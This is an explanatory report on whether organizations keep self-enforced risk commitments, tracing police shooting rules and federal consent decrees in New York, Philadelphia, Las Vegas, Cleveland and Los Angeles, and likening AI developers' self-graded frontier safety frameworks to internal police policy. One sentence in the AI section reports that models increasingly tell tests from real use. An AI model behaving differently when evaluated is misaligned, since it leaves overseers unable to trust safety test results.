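# Do organizations keep the risk commitments they set and enforce themselves? Police departments and AI developers compared

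## What a self-enforced commitment is, and what a court order changes

Organizations whose work can seriously hurt people often write their own rules to prevent harm. A police department, for example, limits when its officers may shoot. A company that builds advanced artificial intelligence publishes a list of dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. A self-set commitment is a rule that an organization writes for itself, can change on its own and enforces on its own. Outside enforcement exists when a body the organization does not control can check whether it complies and impose consequences if it does not.

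Researchers struggle to find out whether organizations keep self-set commitments, and how much outside enforcement adds, because the same kind of organization rarely operates under both arrangements. American police departments are an exception. The great majority of the country's more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies have never had a federal judge supervise how they use force or stop people, but a few dozen have had to reform under an agreement with the federal government. Walker (2021), in *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017*, counted forty such agreements, half of them court orders. Researchers can therefore compare departments that reformed under their own commitments with departments that reformed under a judge's supervision, and in a few cities they can follow one department through both.

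The US Justice Department investigates where allegations are serious, so departments under a court order usually started out worse than the rest. Later differences between the two groups may therefore not be due to the orders alone. *The Civil Rights Division's Pattern and Practice Police Reform Work* (2017) reports that the Justice Department identifies far more places that meet its criteria than it has the staff to investigate. Some badly run departments therefore never came under a court order, and they are a more useful comparison for those that did.

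### The 1994 law

In 1991 a video of Los Angeles police officers beating a motorist, Rodney King, caused national outrage, and the officers' acquittal on state charges the next year set off riots. Congress responded with a short provision in the Violent Crime Control and Law Enforcement Act of 1994, formerly cited as 42 U.S.C. § 14141 and now as 34 U.S.C. § 12601. The text, which the Justice Department reproduces in *Law Enforcement Misconduct Statute 42 U.S.C. § 14141*, forbids any government body to engage in "a pattern or practice" of police conduct that deprives people of their rights under the Constitution or federal law. The Attorney General may sue to end the pattern and can obtain a court order or declaration, but not money.

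Harm to one person, or a single bad act, is usually not enough for a case under the law, as the Justice Department's *Conduct of Law Enforcement Agencies* explains. Only the Attorney General, not individuals, can sue under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming Patterns of Unconstitutional Policing*. A pattern-or-practice investigation, the federal inquiry into whether a department systematically violates people's rights, therefore happens only when the Justice Department chooses to open one.

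The Justice Department's willingness to use the law has changed with the presidency. The Clinton and Obama administrations embraced it, George W. Bush's drastically scaled back its use, and Donald Trump's first administration suspended the program in 2017. Under Joe Biden the department again found unconstitutional policing in several cities. *Trump's DOJ Said Police Reform Was "Factually Unjustified"* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump's second administration dropped oversight in places such as Louisville and Minneapolis in 2025, calling it "factually unjustified". The administration did reach a settlement with Lexington, Mississippi, in October 2026.

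### From an internal policy to a court order

Internal policy is at the bottom of the scale. The chief issues it, can rewrite it, and decides whether to discipline officers who break it. People injured by officers can sue, and federal prosecutors can charge individual officers, but neither kind of case obliges a department to keep a policy that is stricter than the law requires.

The technical assistance letter is one step up. After investigating, the Justice Department writes to the mayor and the police chief with its findings and recommends reforms, which are not legally binding. The George W. Bush administration sent these letters instead of seeking new court orders. Cleveland and Miami each received one, but federal investigators later returned to both cities and obtained binding agreements. Walker takes this as a strong hint that troubled departments need coercion. He also allows that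 the first investigators may have missed abuse that was already there, in which case the letters failed partly because the recommended reforms were too limited.

A memorandum of agreement is a reform agreement that the city and the Justice Department negotiate and sign, often without a judge overseeing it and sometimes without a monitor, an outside person or team that checks and reports on compliance. Walker describes the twenty memoranda in his count as having no enforcement mechanism. The department's guidance to its own lawyers, *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023), instead treats a memorandum as a contract, so the department can sue a city that breaks it. In practice the difference is small, because no judge follows the city's progress unless someone sues. A memorandum is therefore about as strong as the Justice Department's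 willingness to go to court. To address this, the Washington and Cincinnati agreements let the department ask a judge to convert the memorandum into a court order.

The Lexington settlement is a recent agreement without a court order. Lexington is a poor, majority-Black city, and federal investigators had found that its court issued arrest warrants over unpaid fines for more than 650 people, roughly half the population. *DOJ reaches settlement with Mississippi police department* (Bates, 2026) reports that, under the agreement, the police may no longer jail people for unpaid fines without first assessing whether they can pay, and may not set quotas for stops or arrests. The Justice Department must approve police training. If Lexington does not comply, the Justice Department's remedy is to sue.

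The strongest form of commitment is the consent decree, a negotiated reform agreement that a judge enters as a court order. If the city falls short, the Justice Department can file a motion for contempt instead of starting a new case. The judge already knows the history and, as Barge, Friedman and McGough explain in *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, can use the full powers of the court. States can also use consent decrees, and the Minnesota Department of Human Rights has entered into several.

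A court order also changes who decides when the obligation ends. A police chief can withdraw an internal policy with a memo. Under a memorandum without court oversight, the Justice Department judges whether the city has done what it promised, so the agreement is vulnerable whenever a new president takes office. Under a decree, the judge decides. The 2023 guidance partly reflects this difference. It directs federal lawyers to consider a decree when the violations are widespread, when the reforms will outlast several officials' terms, or when the city has not shown enough commitment to carry them out.

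Opponents of court oversight have always had a serious argument, which is that a federal judge and a monitor answer neither to voters nor to the elected mayor who is responsible for the police. The city also generally pays the monitor. Some mayors and chiefs have argued that their departments did not merit intervention. In 2018 the Justice Department limited how long decrees could last and forbade its lawyers to use them for general policy goals, so that responsibility would return to "democratically accountable" local institutions. In 2023 an administration friendly to decrees accepted part of the opponents' argument. Its guidance recommends an annual cap on monitors' fees and a hearing within five years at which the city can argue for release from the decree.

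### A consent decree, step by step

A case begins with a preliminary inquiry by lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, who do not involve the police department concerned. They gather complaints, press reports and court records, and ask whether the allegations, if true, would break federal law and show a pattern rather than scattered incidents. The division has made hundreds of these inquiries. If the answers are yes and the head of the division approves, the division opens a formal investigation. Investigators and hired policing experts read thousands of incident reports, interview officers and residents, and ride along on patrol. Many investigations take more than a year. Of the 69 that the division had opened by January 2017, it closed 26 without a formal finding.

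When investigators find reasonable cause to believe a pattern exists, the division publishes a findings letter, which sets out what officers did and which failures of supervision, training or discipline allowed it. The city must then fight in court or negotiate, and almost every city negotiates. *Early Stages of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2017) explains why Pittsburgh, the first city to face action under the law, did so. Officials there were angry and at first considered fighting in court. But the department's records were too poor to support a defense, the city saw a chance to fund improvements it could not otherwise pay for, and the chief preferred a settlement he could help shape over a court verdict.

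Going to trial is risky. Alamance County in North Carolina spent an estimated $650,000 and won, though it later settled while the government's appeal was pending. Maricopa County in Arizona lost, and by 2016 it had spent or set aside about $72 million.

Consent decree negotiations are confidential and involve few people. Police unions in Seattle and Portland unsuccessfully asked the courts to let them take part. But the city helps write the decree, as it would an internal policy, so the rules are less purely imposed from outside than the phrase "court order" suggests. Once the decree is in place, the city can't change or ignore those rules on its own.

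The agreement becomes a decree when a federal judge approves it. The city then has a long list of numbered obligations. Baltimore's decree, for instance, required the police department to revise its policies on stops and searches, collect better data on them, and have supervisors review them more thoroughly. The judge appoints the monitor, who reports to the court and the public, usually every three or six months.

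To get out of the decree, the department must reach a standard commonly called substantial compliance, though its name and details differ between decrees. Walker gives the Justice Department's working standard as 95% compliance with the required reforms, with some allowance for technical lapses, and the department usually has to hold that level for two consecutive years. Barge and colleagues describe the test as whether the department has put the written requirements into practice across cases and officers. The judge then rules on whether to end the decree. The parties often expect the process to take two to four years, but it often takes far longer. In Oakland, California, the monitor reported in May 2026 that the police had completed all 51 required reforms, and the judge ended federal oversight after 23 years (Associated Press, *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland Police Department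 after 23 years*, 2026).

The early agreements relied on process measures to assess compliance, such as whether the department had written the new policy, hired the staff and run the training. The Justice Department came to see that a city could pass all of these while its officers went on violating people's rights. Later agreements added outcome measures, such as how often officers use force, how often people get hurt, and how often searches turn up anything. Outcome measures are harder to satisfy with paperwork, but they are also harder to interpret because crime and the number of police encounters change over the same years. The agreements require monitors to adjust for such factors.

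### Where AI developers' commitments sit on this scale

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, such as adding specific protections or holding the model back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. That year, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By default, the developer that writes the framework also runs the tests, decides whether a result crosses a threshold, and can revise the document afterwards, so the framework is like a police department's internal policy. The report describes most of this risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are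 beginning to write parts of it into law. Some developers have also admitted an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with staff-like access to their systems and records. The job resembles a monitor's, with the large difference that the company, rather than a judge, lets the evaluator in.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a police department's shooting policy and to an AI company's framework.

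- Did the organization adopt the rule, in a form definite enough that someone could catch it breaking the rule?
- Did its people follow the rule, including when that was inconvenient or expensive?
- Did outcomes change? For police this means people shot, injured or unlawfully searched.
- Did the change last? Backsliding is the return of old practices after an organization has adopted a commitment or after oversight has ended.

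Outcomes are much harder to judge for AI. Police officers use force often enough that a city can compare the number of incidents from year to year. The disasters that frontier safety frameworks mainly aim to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a year without one proves little. Most of the evidence on AI developers is therefore about whether they adopted rules and followed them. Even there, the tests are becoming less reliable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

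The answers can also differ within a single case. Before its consent decree, Cleveland's police department had supervisors investigate officers' use of force and send their reports up the chain of command. Supervisors wrote reports, and commanders approved them. But federal investigators, whose 2014 findings Walker summarizes, concluded that supervisors routinely made little effort to establish whether the force was justified, that commanders passed almost all the inadequate reports without comment, and that officers were using force on people already in handcuffs. The department had adopted the rule and mostly followed it in form, but there was no sign that it restrained officers. A measure that counted completed reviews would have rated the department well.

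## New York, Philadelphia and Las Vegas: police rules that worked without a court

New York's police department set up its own review system in 1972, without a court order, and shootings by officers fell sharply. Its results were better than those of Cleveland's department.

### New York, 1972

Before 1972 the main limit on New York officers was state law, which allowed deadly force to defend life or to make an arrest for certain violent felonies. Prosecutors rarely enforced such laws against police. A study from the period found that courts punished three of 1,500 officers who had shot at people.

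On August 18, 1972, the department issued a stricter rule. Officers had to try every other reasonable means before firing, even to stop a felony or defend themselves. They could not fire warning shots or shoot where they might endanger innocent people. They could shoot at a moving vehicle only if its occupants were using deadly force by some means other than the vehicle.

The order also created a Firearms Discharge Review Board to examine every shot an officer fired, including misses. The department's highest-ranking officer chaired it, and it could hold hearings and question the officer, the officer's commander and civilian witnesses. By August 1976 the board had decided 2,155 cases. It found 71% within the law and department policy, and recommended retraining in 18%, discipline in 8% and criminal charges in 1%. Officers acquitted in court still faced a disciplinary trial within the department.

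James Fyfe, who worked at the city's police academy, measured the order's effect in *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion* (1978). He compared the 19 months before the order with the 40 months after it, using the reports officers had to file whenever they fired a gun or suffered a serious assault.

| Weekly average | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who fired | 18.4 | 12.9 |
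| Officers who fired to stop a crime or an escape | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| People police wounded | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| People police killed | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Officers injured in the line of duty | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Officers killed in the line of duty | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Part of the 30% drop in officers firing their guns came from the ban on warning shots, which had hurt few people. But the rule also reduced shooting at people. Excluding warning shots, accidents, suicides and shots at animals, Fyfe's counts work out to about 12.6 officers firing a week before the rule and 9.3 after it, a fall of roughly a quarter. The drop was steepest for shots fired to stop a crime, often at someone running away.

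Some of the change was only in how officers reported their shots. After the department banned warning shots, Fyfe found a surprising increase in officers who said they had tripped on a curb while chasing a suspect and accidentally fired into the air. The board usually recommended discipline for a warning shot but only a retraining class for an accident. Counts of people wounded and killed are harder to falsify, and they fell by more than a third.

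Homicides were about as common in 1975 as in 1972, and arrests for violent felonies rose every year, so falling crime does not explain the decline in police shootings. Timing is a more serious problem, because shootings had jumped in early 1972 and were already falling from their peak when the rule took effect. Some decline was therefore likely anyway. But police shooting incidents were also 29% lower in 1975 than in 1971, before that jump (448 compared with 630), while violent-felony arrests were 30% higher.

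Police critics of such rules feared that officers would hesitate and be killed. In New York, fewer officers were hurt or killed after the change. Fyfe did not attribute the whole decline to the rule, partly because the Black Liberation Army, a militant group, had carried out most of its unprovoked attacks on police before the change. It is safer to conclude only that the restriction did not make the job more dangerous.

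### Philadelphia, 1974 and 1980

Philadelphia's police department dropped its shooting rule and later brought it back, which makes the city a better test of whether such rules matter than New York, where the department kept its rule. White (2000) reports in *Assessing the Impact of Administrative Policy on Use of Deadly Force* that in the early 1970s Pennsylvania law still let police shoot at any fleeing felon, but the department's manual allowed officers to shoot only to protect life, or to stop certain violent felons once they had exhausted every other means. White doubts that the department enforced this under Mayor Frank Rizzo, who favored rough treatment of criminals. Cory (1981), in *Philadelphia*, even describes the policy adopted in 1980 as the city's first written one.

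In June 1973 the state legislature tightened the law, partly because of brutality allegations against Philadelphia's police. The department responded in December 1974 by abolishing its own rule. Rizzo and his police commissioner, Joseph O'Neill, argued that the legislature had not properly defined which felonies were "forcible" and that the new law was invalid until it did. O'Neill also moved shooting investigations from Internal Affairs to the Homicide Bureau. According to a 1979 Justice Department memo, the chief of detectives would not discipline or even admonish officers for bad on-duty shootings.

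For almost six years the Philadelphia police department had no formal shooting policy, though the stricter state law remained in force, and police shootings rose by an average of 20% a year. Fyfe found that between 1975 and 1978 Philadelphia officers were 37 times as likely as New York officers to shoot at unarmed people who were not attacking anyone. Most of those shootings broke state law, but no officer was arrested or charged.

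Voters elected a reformer, Bill Green, as mayor in 1979. His police commissioner, Morton Solomon, restored essentially the same policy in 1980, and fatal shootings dropped 67% in a year.

White also compared longer periods, using internal investigations of shootings in which police wounded or killed someone. These fell from 9.7 a year per 1,000 officers in 1970–1978 to 4.4 in 1987–1992. White separated shootings of armed people from those he called elective, in which the person had no weapon and officers usually had another choice. Elective shootings fell 80%, from 3.5 to 0.7 per 1,000 officers, while the others fell 40%, from 6.2 to 3.7, which is the pattern a rule against avoidable shootings should produce.

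These averages are crude. The first period combines about five years with a rule on paper and four years without one, so its average probably understates how often officers fired once the rule was gone. White could not find the department's records for 1979 to 1986, the years around the restoration. In 1985, during that gap, the Supreme Court ruled in *Tennessee v. Garner* against shooting fleeing suspects who pose no danger. The department's policy already complied, but the ruling made such shootings riskier for any city and may have caused part of the long-run decline. The ruling can't explain the one-year fall after the 1980 policy, which came well before it.

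Two other studies support White's conclusion. White (2001), in *Controlling police decisions to use deadly force*, tested more than two decades of Philadelphia data for breaks in the trend and found that shootings rose substantially after the repeal and dropped again after the 1980 policy. Fyfe (1988), in *Police Shooting*, compared ten large jurisdictions and found that the departments' policies and philosophies seemed to matter a good deal, while differences in their surroundings did not explain their different shooting rates.

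Philadelphia's experience doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about courts. In March 1973 a federal judge put the department under an order, mainly over how it handled complaints and used force, and the Supreme Court lifted the order in 1976. The department abolished its shooting rule between those two rulings. Neither a stricter state law nor the court order kept the rule in place. The change that reduced shootings came from an election, but Rizzo had won elections too.

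### Las Vegas, from 2010

The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department had a record 25 shootings in 2010. That year it set up a team to review officers' tactics and decisions after each shooting. In late 2011 the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* ran a five-part series on police shootings and how rarely officers faced consequences for them. That December an officer with a rifle killed Stanley Gibson, an unarmed man sitting in his car.

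The sheriff, Doug Gillespie, turned to the Justice Department's Office of Community Oriented Policing Services, which advises police departments that ask for help but can't compel them to do anything. The Nevada Independent reports that Las Vegas was the first agency to go through what the office called collaborative reform. The police department joined voluntarily, but it was under pressure. In January 2012, the month it signed up, two civil rights groups petitioned the Civil Rights Division for an investigation that could have led to a consent decree.

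The office hired a contractor, CNA, to examine the department's shootings, policies and training. *Collaborative Reform Process* (Stewart, Fachner and colleagues, 2012) presented the results, and CNA then spent a year checking the department's progress through site visits, regular calls and more than 500 documents. *Collaborative Reform Model* (Fachner and Carter, 2014) reported that the department had completed 72 of 80 reforms, or 90%. That figure overstates what the process achieved, since the department had finished 39 of the 80 before the 2012 report came out. It completed 33 of the 41 new recommendations, or 80%.

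Some important work remained unfinished. Black people made up a third of those police shot between 2007 and 2013, but 10 of the 16 who were unarmed. CNA had recommended training in impartial policing, but by early 2014 no officer had received it. The department also declined to video-record its interviews with officers who had fired their weapons, and the police union kept advising officers not to give interviews to criminal investigators.

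The biggest change in Las Vegas was in how the department judged shootings. Its review board had looked only at the moment an officer fired. It could rule a shooting only "justified" or "not justified", and it almost always ruled it justified. No officer had ever lost a job over a shooting. From June 2012 the board could also fault an officer's tactics and decisions. In its next 13 cases it judged 26 officers who had used deadly force and criticized seven. Together with a companion board, which reviewed everyone else involved, it recommended firing two officers. The sheriff agreed in one case, but the officer retired first. In the other, he reduced the penalty to a 40-hour suspension.

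Shootings averaged 1.48 a month from 2007 until the federal review began in January 2012, and 0.96 a month over the next two years, a 35% drop. Fachner and Carter were optimistic but did not claim to know which reform was responsible. The drop in their figures is significant whether the "after" period starts with the new review team in 2010, the newspaper series in 2011 or the federal review in 2012. The comparison also includes the record year in the "before" period, so almost any later period would look like an improvement.

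Police shootings in Las Vegas rose from 11 in 2012 to 16 in 2015, and fatal ones rose from 4 to 11, according to *Assessment of the Collaborative Reform Initiative*, a follow-up study by Collins, Cole and colleagues about two years after federal involvement ended. They saw little long-term change in the annual number of shootings, which averaged 14.6 from 1991 to 2015. But the area's population more than doubled between 1991 and 2013, so a flat count means a lower rate per resident.

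A decade later, police shootings fell 59% in a single year, from 17 in 2024 to 7 in 2025, while violent crime fell only 4.3%, according to the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department's *State of Department 2026* (2026). KTNV, a local television station, reports that 7 was the lowest total in five years. Because the count can change this much in one year, the 35% drop that followed the reforms may partly reflect ordinary variation. Las Vegas is good evidence that a department will carry out most of a published list of reforms without a judge, but weaker evidence that the reforms permanently reduced shootings.

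### Why officers followed the rules

Gunshots are easy to count. Fyfe thought New York officers would seldom hide one, because the city is crowded, officers rarely worked alone, and they faced charges for not reporting even a justified shot. The review board therefore had nearly complete information about shots fired. A rule against rudeness or unfair stops would be much harder to check.

New York officers also had reason to expect consequences, since the board recommended discipline or criminal charges in about one case in eleven. In Philadelphia, the detectives who investigated shootings worked under a chief who did not believe in punishing officers, and an unenforced state law made no visible difference. Even a chief who is willing to punish officers can be overruled. After the 1980 reform, Philadelphia fired an officer who had shot a man lying face down in the street, but an arbitrator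 gave him his job back.

The rules had much less effect on conduct they did not cover. Philadelphia's rules covered when officers could shoot, but not when they should carry a gun or step in while off duty. The rate of shootings at armed people fell 44% for on-duty officers but only 18% for off-duty officers. Las Vegas designed its reviews for shootings. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Non-shooting deaths involving Vegas police often have less official scrutiny* describes two people who died in 2021 after officers restrained them. The department filed only basic "dead body" reports, and the team that reviews every police shooting reviewed neither death.

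Successes like these are probably not typical. White lists similar results from Oakland, Omaha, Kansas City, Los Angeles, Dallas and Memphis, but researchers are more likely to write about cities where something changed. A 1977 study that Fyfe cites found many police shooting policies vague or self-contradictory and expressed doubt that they influenced officers. Cleveland's voluntary agreement with the Justice Department failed.

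O'Neill abolished Philadelphia's rule without needing anyone's permission, and a change of chief later mattered in Pittsburgh too. Las Vegas has done better so far. Its sheriff is elected and does not answer to a mayor. Gillespie's successor, Joe Lombardo, kept the reforms, put the 2012 report on the reading list for promotion exams and left the internal oversight office reporting to the top of the department. Collins and colleagues interviewed more than 70 members of the department and found that nearly all generally supported the reforms.

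## Cleveland and Los Angeles: the same department before and under a court order

Police in Cleveland and Los Angeles each tried to reform without court oversight, fell back into serious misconduct, and then came under a consent decree. Comparing each department with itself before and under the decree avoids comparing troubled departments with healthier ones. Cleveland comes closest to an experiment because the Justice Department investigated its police twice for the same kind of misconduct, and chose a weak remedy the first time and a strong one the second.

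### Cleveland's first agreement

*Cleveland's Second Chance at Police Reform* (Childress, 2015) dates the first investigation to late 1999. Federal investigators found that the police had no written rule about hitting people on the head with hard objects such as flashlights. Officers investigating a colleague's use of force did not always interview witnesses or gather forensic evidence. In 2002 the Justice Department sent the city its technical assistance letter. Police Chief Edward Lohn replied in December 2003 with a list of the changes he had made.

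In February 2004 the two sides turned that list into a memorandum of agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreement to Conclude DOJ’s Investigation* (2004), which lists four main reforms. Officers could no longer fire at a moving vehicle unless someone was in imminent danger, they had no other option and, where feasible, they had given a warning. Training now included scenarios from real Cleveland incidents. A new team would review shootings for lessons about tactics and equipment. The police department's Use of Deadly Force Investigation Team would examine every shooting by an officer. In return, the Justice Department gave up its right to sue over any pattern of excessive force up to that date.

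The city's remaining duties were light. It had to submit the investigation team's procedures for approval, send videotapes of its training, show federal lawyers any revised policy on deadly force before issuing it, and open its files to them. No judge or monitor oversaw the agreement. If the city fell short, the Justice Department had to give it 60 days to fix the problem before it could file a new lawsuit. Otherwise the agreement expired after a year.

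The agreement's tests were all process measures, and none depended on whether officers shot or injured fewer people. Cleveland passed them, and the Justice Department released the city in March 2005.

### How a department that complied could relapse

Before the end of 2005, Cleveland officers had killed four more people. One was Brandon McCloud, a 15-year-old who was holding a knife when police shot him in his bedroom. They had come to question him about a robbery. Four deaths are too few to show that the agreement failed. According to a Cleveland *Plain Dealer* count that Childress also cites, the most violent stretch was from January 2002 to February 2004, before the agreement took effect. The newspaper found 61 police shootings between 2000 and 2014, 32 of them fatal. Prosecutors, the police or a grand jury had judged every one justified.

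On November 29, 2012, an officer mistook a car's backfire for gunshots. More than 100 officers joined the chase, in violation of department policy, and 13 of them fired 137 rounds at the car. Both people inside, Timothy Russell and Malissa Williams, were unarmed, and each had more than 20 gunshot wounds. Ohio's attorney general blamed a "systemic failure" in the department. Mayor Frank Jackson and others asked the Justice Department to come back, and it did in March 2013.

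The U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Cleveland Division of Police* (2014) reviewed nearly 600 uses of force from 2010 to 2013. It acknowledges that most were reasonable but describes a pattern of officers shooting people who posed no immediate threat, hitting people on the head with guns, and using Tasers, pepper spray and fists on people they had already subdued. By its own count, the police department had disciplined at most 51 of its 1,500 officers in connection with force over about three and a half years. In most of those cases, the punishment was for a procedural violation, such as not filing a report, or the charges had not been upheld. Only six officers were suspended for improper force. Many internal affairs investigators would find against an officer only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction.

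The Justice Department concluded that Cleveland had either not fully carried out many of the 2004 reforms or not kept them up. If the city never finished the reforms, the federal lawyers were wrong to release it from the agreement in 2005. If it finished them and later let them lapse, the lawyers were right at the time, but the agreement lasted only one year, so they had no way to see whether the reforms continued into the second.

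The department had a Use of Deadly Force Investigation Team, as the agreement required. But some of the investigators responsible for deadly-force cases admitted to federal officials that they tried to cast the accused officer in the most positive light possible. A reviewer can't detect this bias by checking that a department has a team and a manual.

Some of the 2014 findings were not relapses, because the first agreement covered only deadly force and much of the later misconduct involved Tasers, spray and blows. The agreement also left out at least one problem the first investigators had found, which was that the city's office for civilian complaints was understaffed and slow. A decade later, investigators found the same faults there, some of them worse.

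### The 2015 decree

In 2015 the Justice Department insisted on a consent decree and a monitor, citing the failure of the first agreement as a reason. The new terms, which Judge Solomon Oliver Jr. approved that June, differed from the old ones in scope, in who checked compliance, and in how the city could be released from them.

| | 2004 agreement | 2015 decree |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Deadly force | Eleven areas, including all force, searches, complaints, supervision and community relations |
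| Who checked | Justice Department lawyers | A court-appointed monitor, reporting publicly every six months |
| How it ended | After one year, unless the Justice Department sued | After two years of compliance (one for searches), with the burden of proof on the city |
| Remedy if the city fell short | 60 days' notice, then a new lawsuit | A motion before the same judge |

Cleveland police used less force in the decree's early years, according to monitors' reports summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. City of Cleveland*, an online history of the case. In August 2018 the monitor found that use of force had decreased under the new policies. In July 2020 the monitor reported that officers were using less force, while crime since 2017 had been steady or falling in every major category but rape. Injuries to officers and to the people they confronted were also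 falling. But the department's new habits did not hold up under the stress of the protests that followed George Floyd's killing in 2020. The monitoring team found that police had not properly reported their use of force or recorded events on body cameras.

The city's best result came from a later review of 272 force cases, nearly all from 2024. The monitor judged the force necessary, proportional and reasonable in 97% of cases, and found that officers had failed to make reasonable efforts to calm the situation first in only 5%. But there is no comparable percentage from 2005 or 2014, so nobody can say how much the department improved. The 97% figure also covers only the lower two of the department's three levels of force, which exclude deadly force, the subject of the first agreement.

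Results on searches were weaker. In the monitor's 2025 assessment, 15% of pat-downs lacked a stated reason to suspect that the person was armed or involved in a crime, and 9% of traffic stops lacked a clear legal basis. Black people made up 62.9% of people stopped in traffic in 2024, more than their share of the population, though the monitor cautioned that a disparity alone is not evidence of intentional bias.

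The decree's effect is clearest in disputes over records. For more than seven years, the city had given the monitor and the Justice Department access to police databases. In December 2023 it cut off the access they needed to review use of force and accountability, arguing that unredacted records might violate Ohio law. The Justice Department filed a motion in February 2024, and Oliver restored access on March 7. Under the 2004 agreement, federal lawyers would have had to give 60 days' notice and start a new case.

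Even under a judge's supervision, some problems took years to fix. The civilian complaints office had unfinished cases going back to 2014, and Oliver had to intervene when the city missed deadlines it had agreed to. The office cleared that backlog by July 2020, then built up another. It began to catch up only in 2024, under a new administrator who worked closely with the monitor. In 2025 it closed 316 investigations, up from 150 the year before, and the average investigation time fell from 256 days to 85.

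### Who pays, and who decides when it is over

City officials objected to the cost of the monitor from the start, and Jackson said in 2015 that the city could not pay all of it. Ideastream Public Media (2025) reported that by 2023 Cleveland's law director was questioning whether the city should pay a monitoring team member for six hours spent watching a meeting of the Force Review Board, the police panel that examines serious uses of force. The monitoring team later found that the board's reviews had become less rigorous after a change of leadership, which is hard to notice without watching the board at work.

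In 2025 Oliver largely upheld the disputed bills. The city appealed, then dropped the appeal. Karl Racine left as monitor that August, and Oliver appointed Christine Cole, the fourth person to hold the job.

The Justice Department at first sided with the monitor. Signal Cleveland, a local news site, reported that federal lawyers called one of the city's challenges to the monitor's work "yet another distraction", and that three of them withdrew from the case a few days later. On February 19, 2026, the Justice Department joined the city in asking Oliver to end the decree. Mayor Justin Bibb, a Democrat, said the request was not a response to pressure from the Trump administration, according to WYSU (2026), and that the monitor would stay for at least a year.

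Cleveland's lawyers made a serious case that the city had met the core requirements on force, mental-health crises and searches, and that the Constitution did not require the rest of the decree. They argued that if officers now use force lawfully, a court should not supervise the city's performance reviews. The monitor had given every crisis-response requirement one of its top two grades, and the city's crisis training had become a national model.

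Oliver refused in May in a 74-page *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2026). The monitor had formally assessed 174 of the decree's paragraphs and given 53 of them, or 30%, the top grade, which the decree requires for release. Nearly half had the next grade down. None of the 152 paragraphs still awaiting formal assessment had the top grade. The city and the Justice Department had not addressed the requirement to stay in compliance for two years. Oliver also rejected the idea that only the sections on force and searches counted, because federal investigators had traced the excessive force to weak supervision and discipline. He cited the 2004 agreement as a reason to insist on the two-year requirement.

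Some of the shortfalls he listed, such as policies that are hard to find on the department's website, are much less serious than unconstitutional force. The number of unfinished paragraphs is also partly due to the monitors' pace, since the comprehensive assessments began to appear only in 2025, ten years into the decree. But the city had signed those terms, and a two-year test can detect backsliding like the weakening of the Force Review Board, which the 2004 agreement could not do.

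Oliver reappointed Cole as monitor through June 2027. The Justice Department then appealed in July 2026, according to News 5 Cleveland's *U.S. Department of Justice to appeal ruling that kept Cleveland police reforms*. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing that November.

If the appeal succeeds, enforcement will pass largely to local bodies that are still unsteady. In 2021, voters strengthened the Cleveland Community Police Commission, a panel of residents. The city has twice gone before Oliver for withholding records from the commission, and it apparently did not tell the commission about the motion to end the decree. The Cleveland Community Police Commission (2026) argued, in a brief that Oliver declined to accept, that the local oversight bodies worked well under the decree but might struggle without the court and the monitor. In November, Lewis (2026) described resident-led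 oversight as a struggle in Cleveland and across the country.

### Los Angeles, 1991 to 2001

Los Angeles went through a similar sequence, with a longer voluntary phase. After the Rodney King beating, the city turned to an independent commission led by Warren Christopher. The Christopher Commission's July 1991 report attributed much of the police department's excessive force to a group of officers whom supervisors could have identified but did not control. From 1986 to 1990, about 1,800 officers had faced allegations of excessive force or improper tactics. Of these, 183 had four or more allegations, and 44 had six or more.

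The commission recommended term limits for the police chief, an inspector general working for the city's civilian Police Commission, and a computer system to track complaints against each officer and the officer's uses of force so that supervisors could step in early. It had no power to enforce these recommendations. Voters imposed the term limits in 1992 and later approved the inspector general. The first inspector general resigned in 1998 after a dispute over how much she could investigate. The reforms that went through were mostly ones that voters could enact. The tracking system required the department to monitor its own officers, and the department never built a full one on its own.

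In 1999 Rafael Pérez, an officer caught stealing cocaine from the department's evidence storage, began describing crimes by the anti-gang unit in the Rampart area west of downtown. He and his partner had shot an unarmed man, Javier Ovando, in 1996, planted a gun on him and testified against him. Ovando was paralyzed and received a 23-year sentence. Pérez accused about 70 officers of misconduct. Investigators could not prove many of the accusations, but courts overturned more than 100 convictions. The shooting came five years after the Christopher Commission's report, when the department was supposed to be reforming itself.

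The Justice Department threatened to sue in 2000, and the city accepted a consent decree, which a federal judge entered in June 2001. The decree required the tracking system that the commission had recommended a decade earlier. The department missed the five-year deadline for compliance, and in 2006 the judge extended the decree by three years. The tracking system came into use only in the decree's later years.

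### The Harvard evaluation and its critics

In *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree*, Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009) of Harvard's Kennedy School examined how the department had changed. They spent hundreds of hours observing officers and commanders, analyzed police records on crime, stops, arrests, complaints and force, and surveyed residents, officers and people the police had recently arrested.

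The results were favorable. The use of serious force had fallen every year since 2004, and 83% of residents said the police were doing a good or excellent job. Officers made more stops and arrests in 2008 than in 2002, although many complained that the decree discouraged them from police work. A larger share of stops also ended in arrest, and prosecutors filed felony charges in a larger share of arrests. Serious crime fell over the same years.

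Racial gaps remained. Black people were 22% of those arrested from 2004 to 2008 but 31% of those on whom officers used the most serious kinds of force. A study by Ian Ayres, a Yale law professor, published by the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, had already found that police were more than twice as likely to frisk Black people they stopped as white people, but less likely to find weapons on the Black people they frisked. Critics like these did not see the rise in stops as proof of good policing. The chief, William Bratton, had commissioned the Harvard study while he was seeking release from the decree. That does not make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the official records than to the study's overall verdict.

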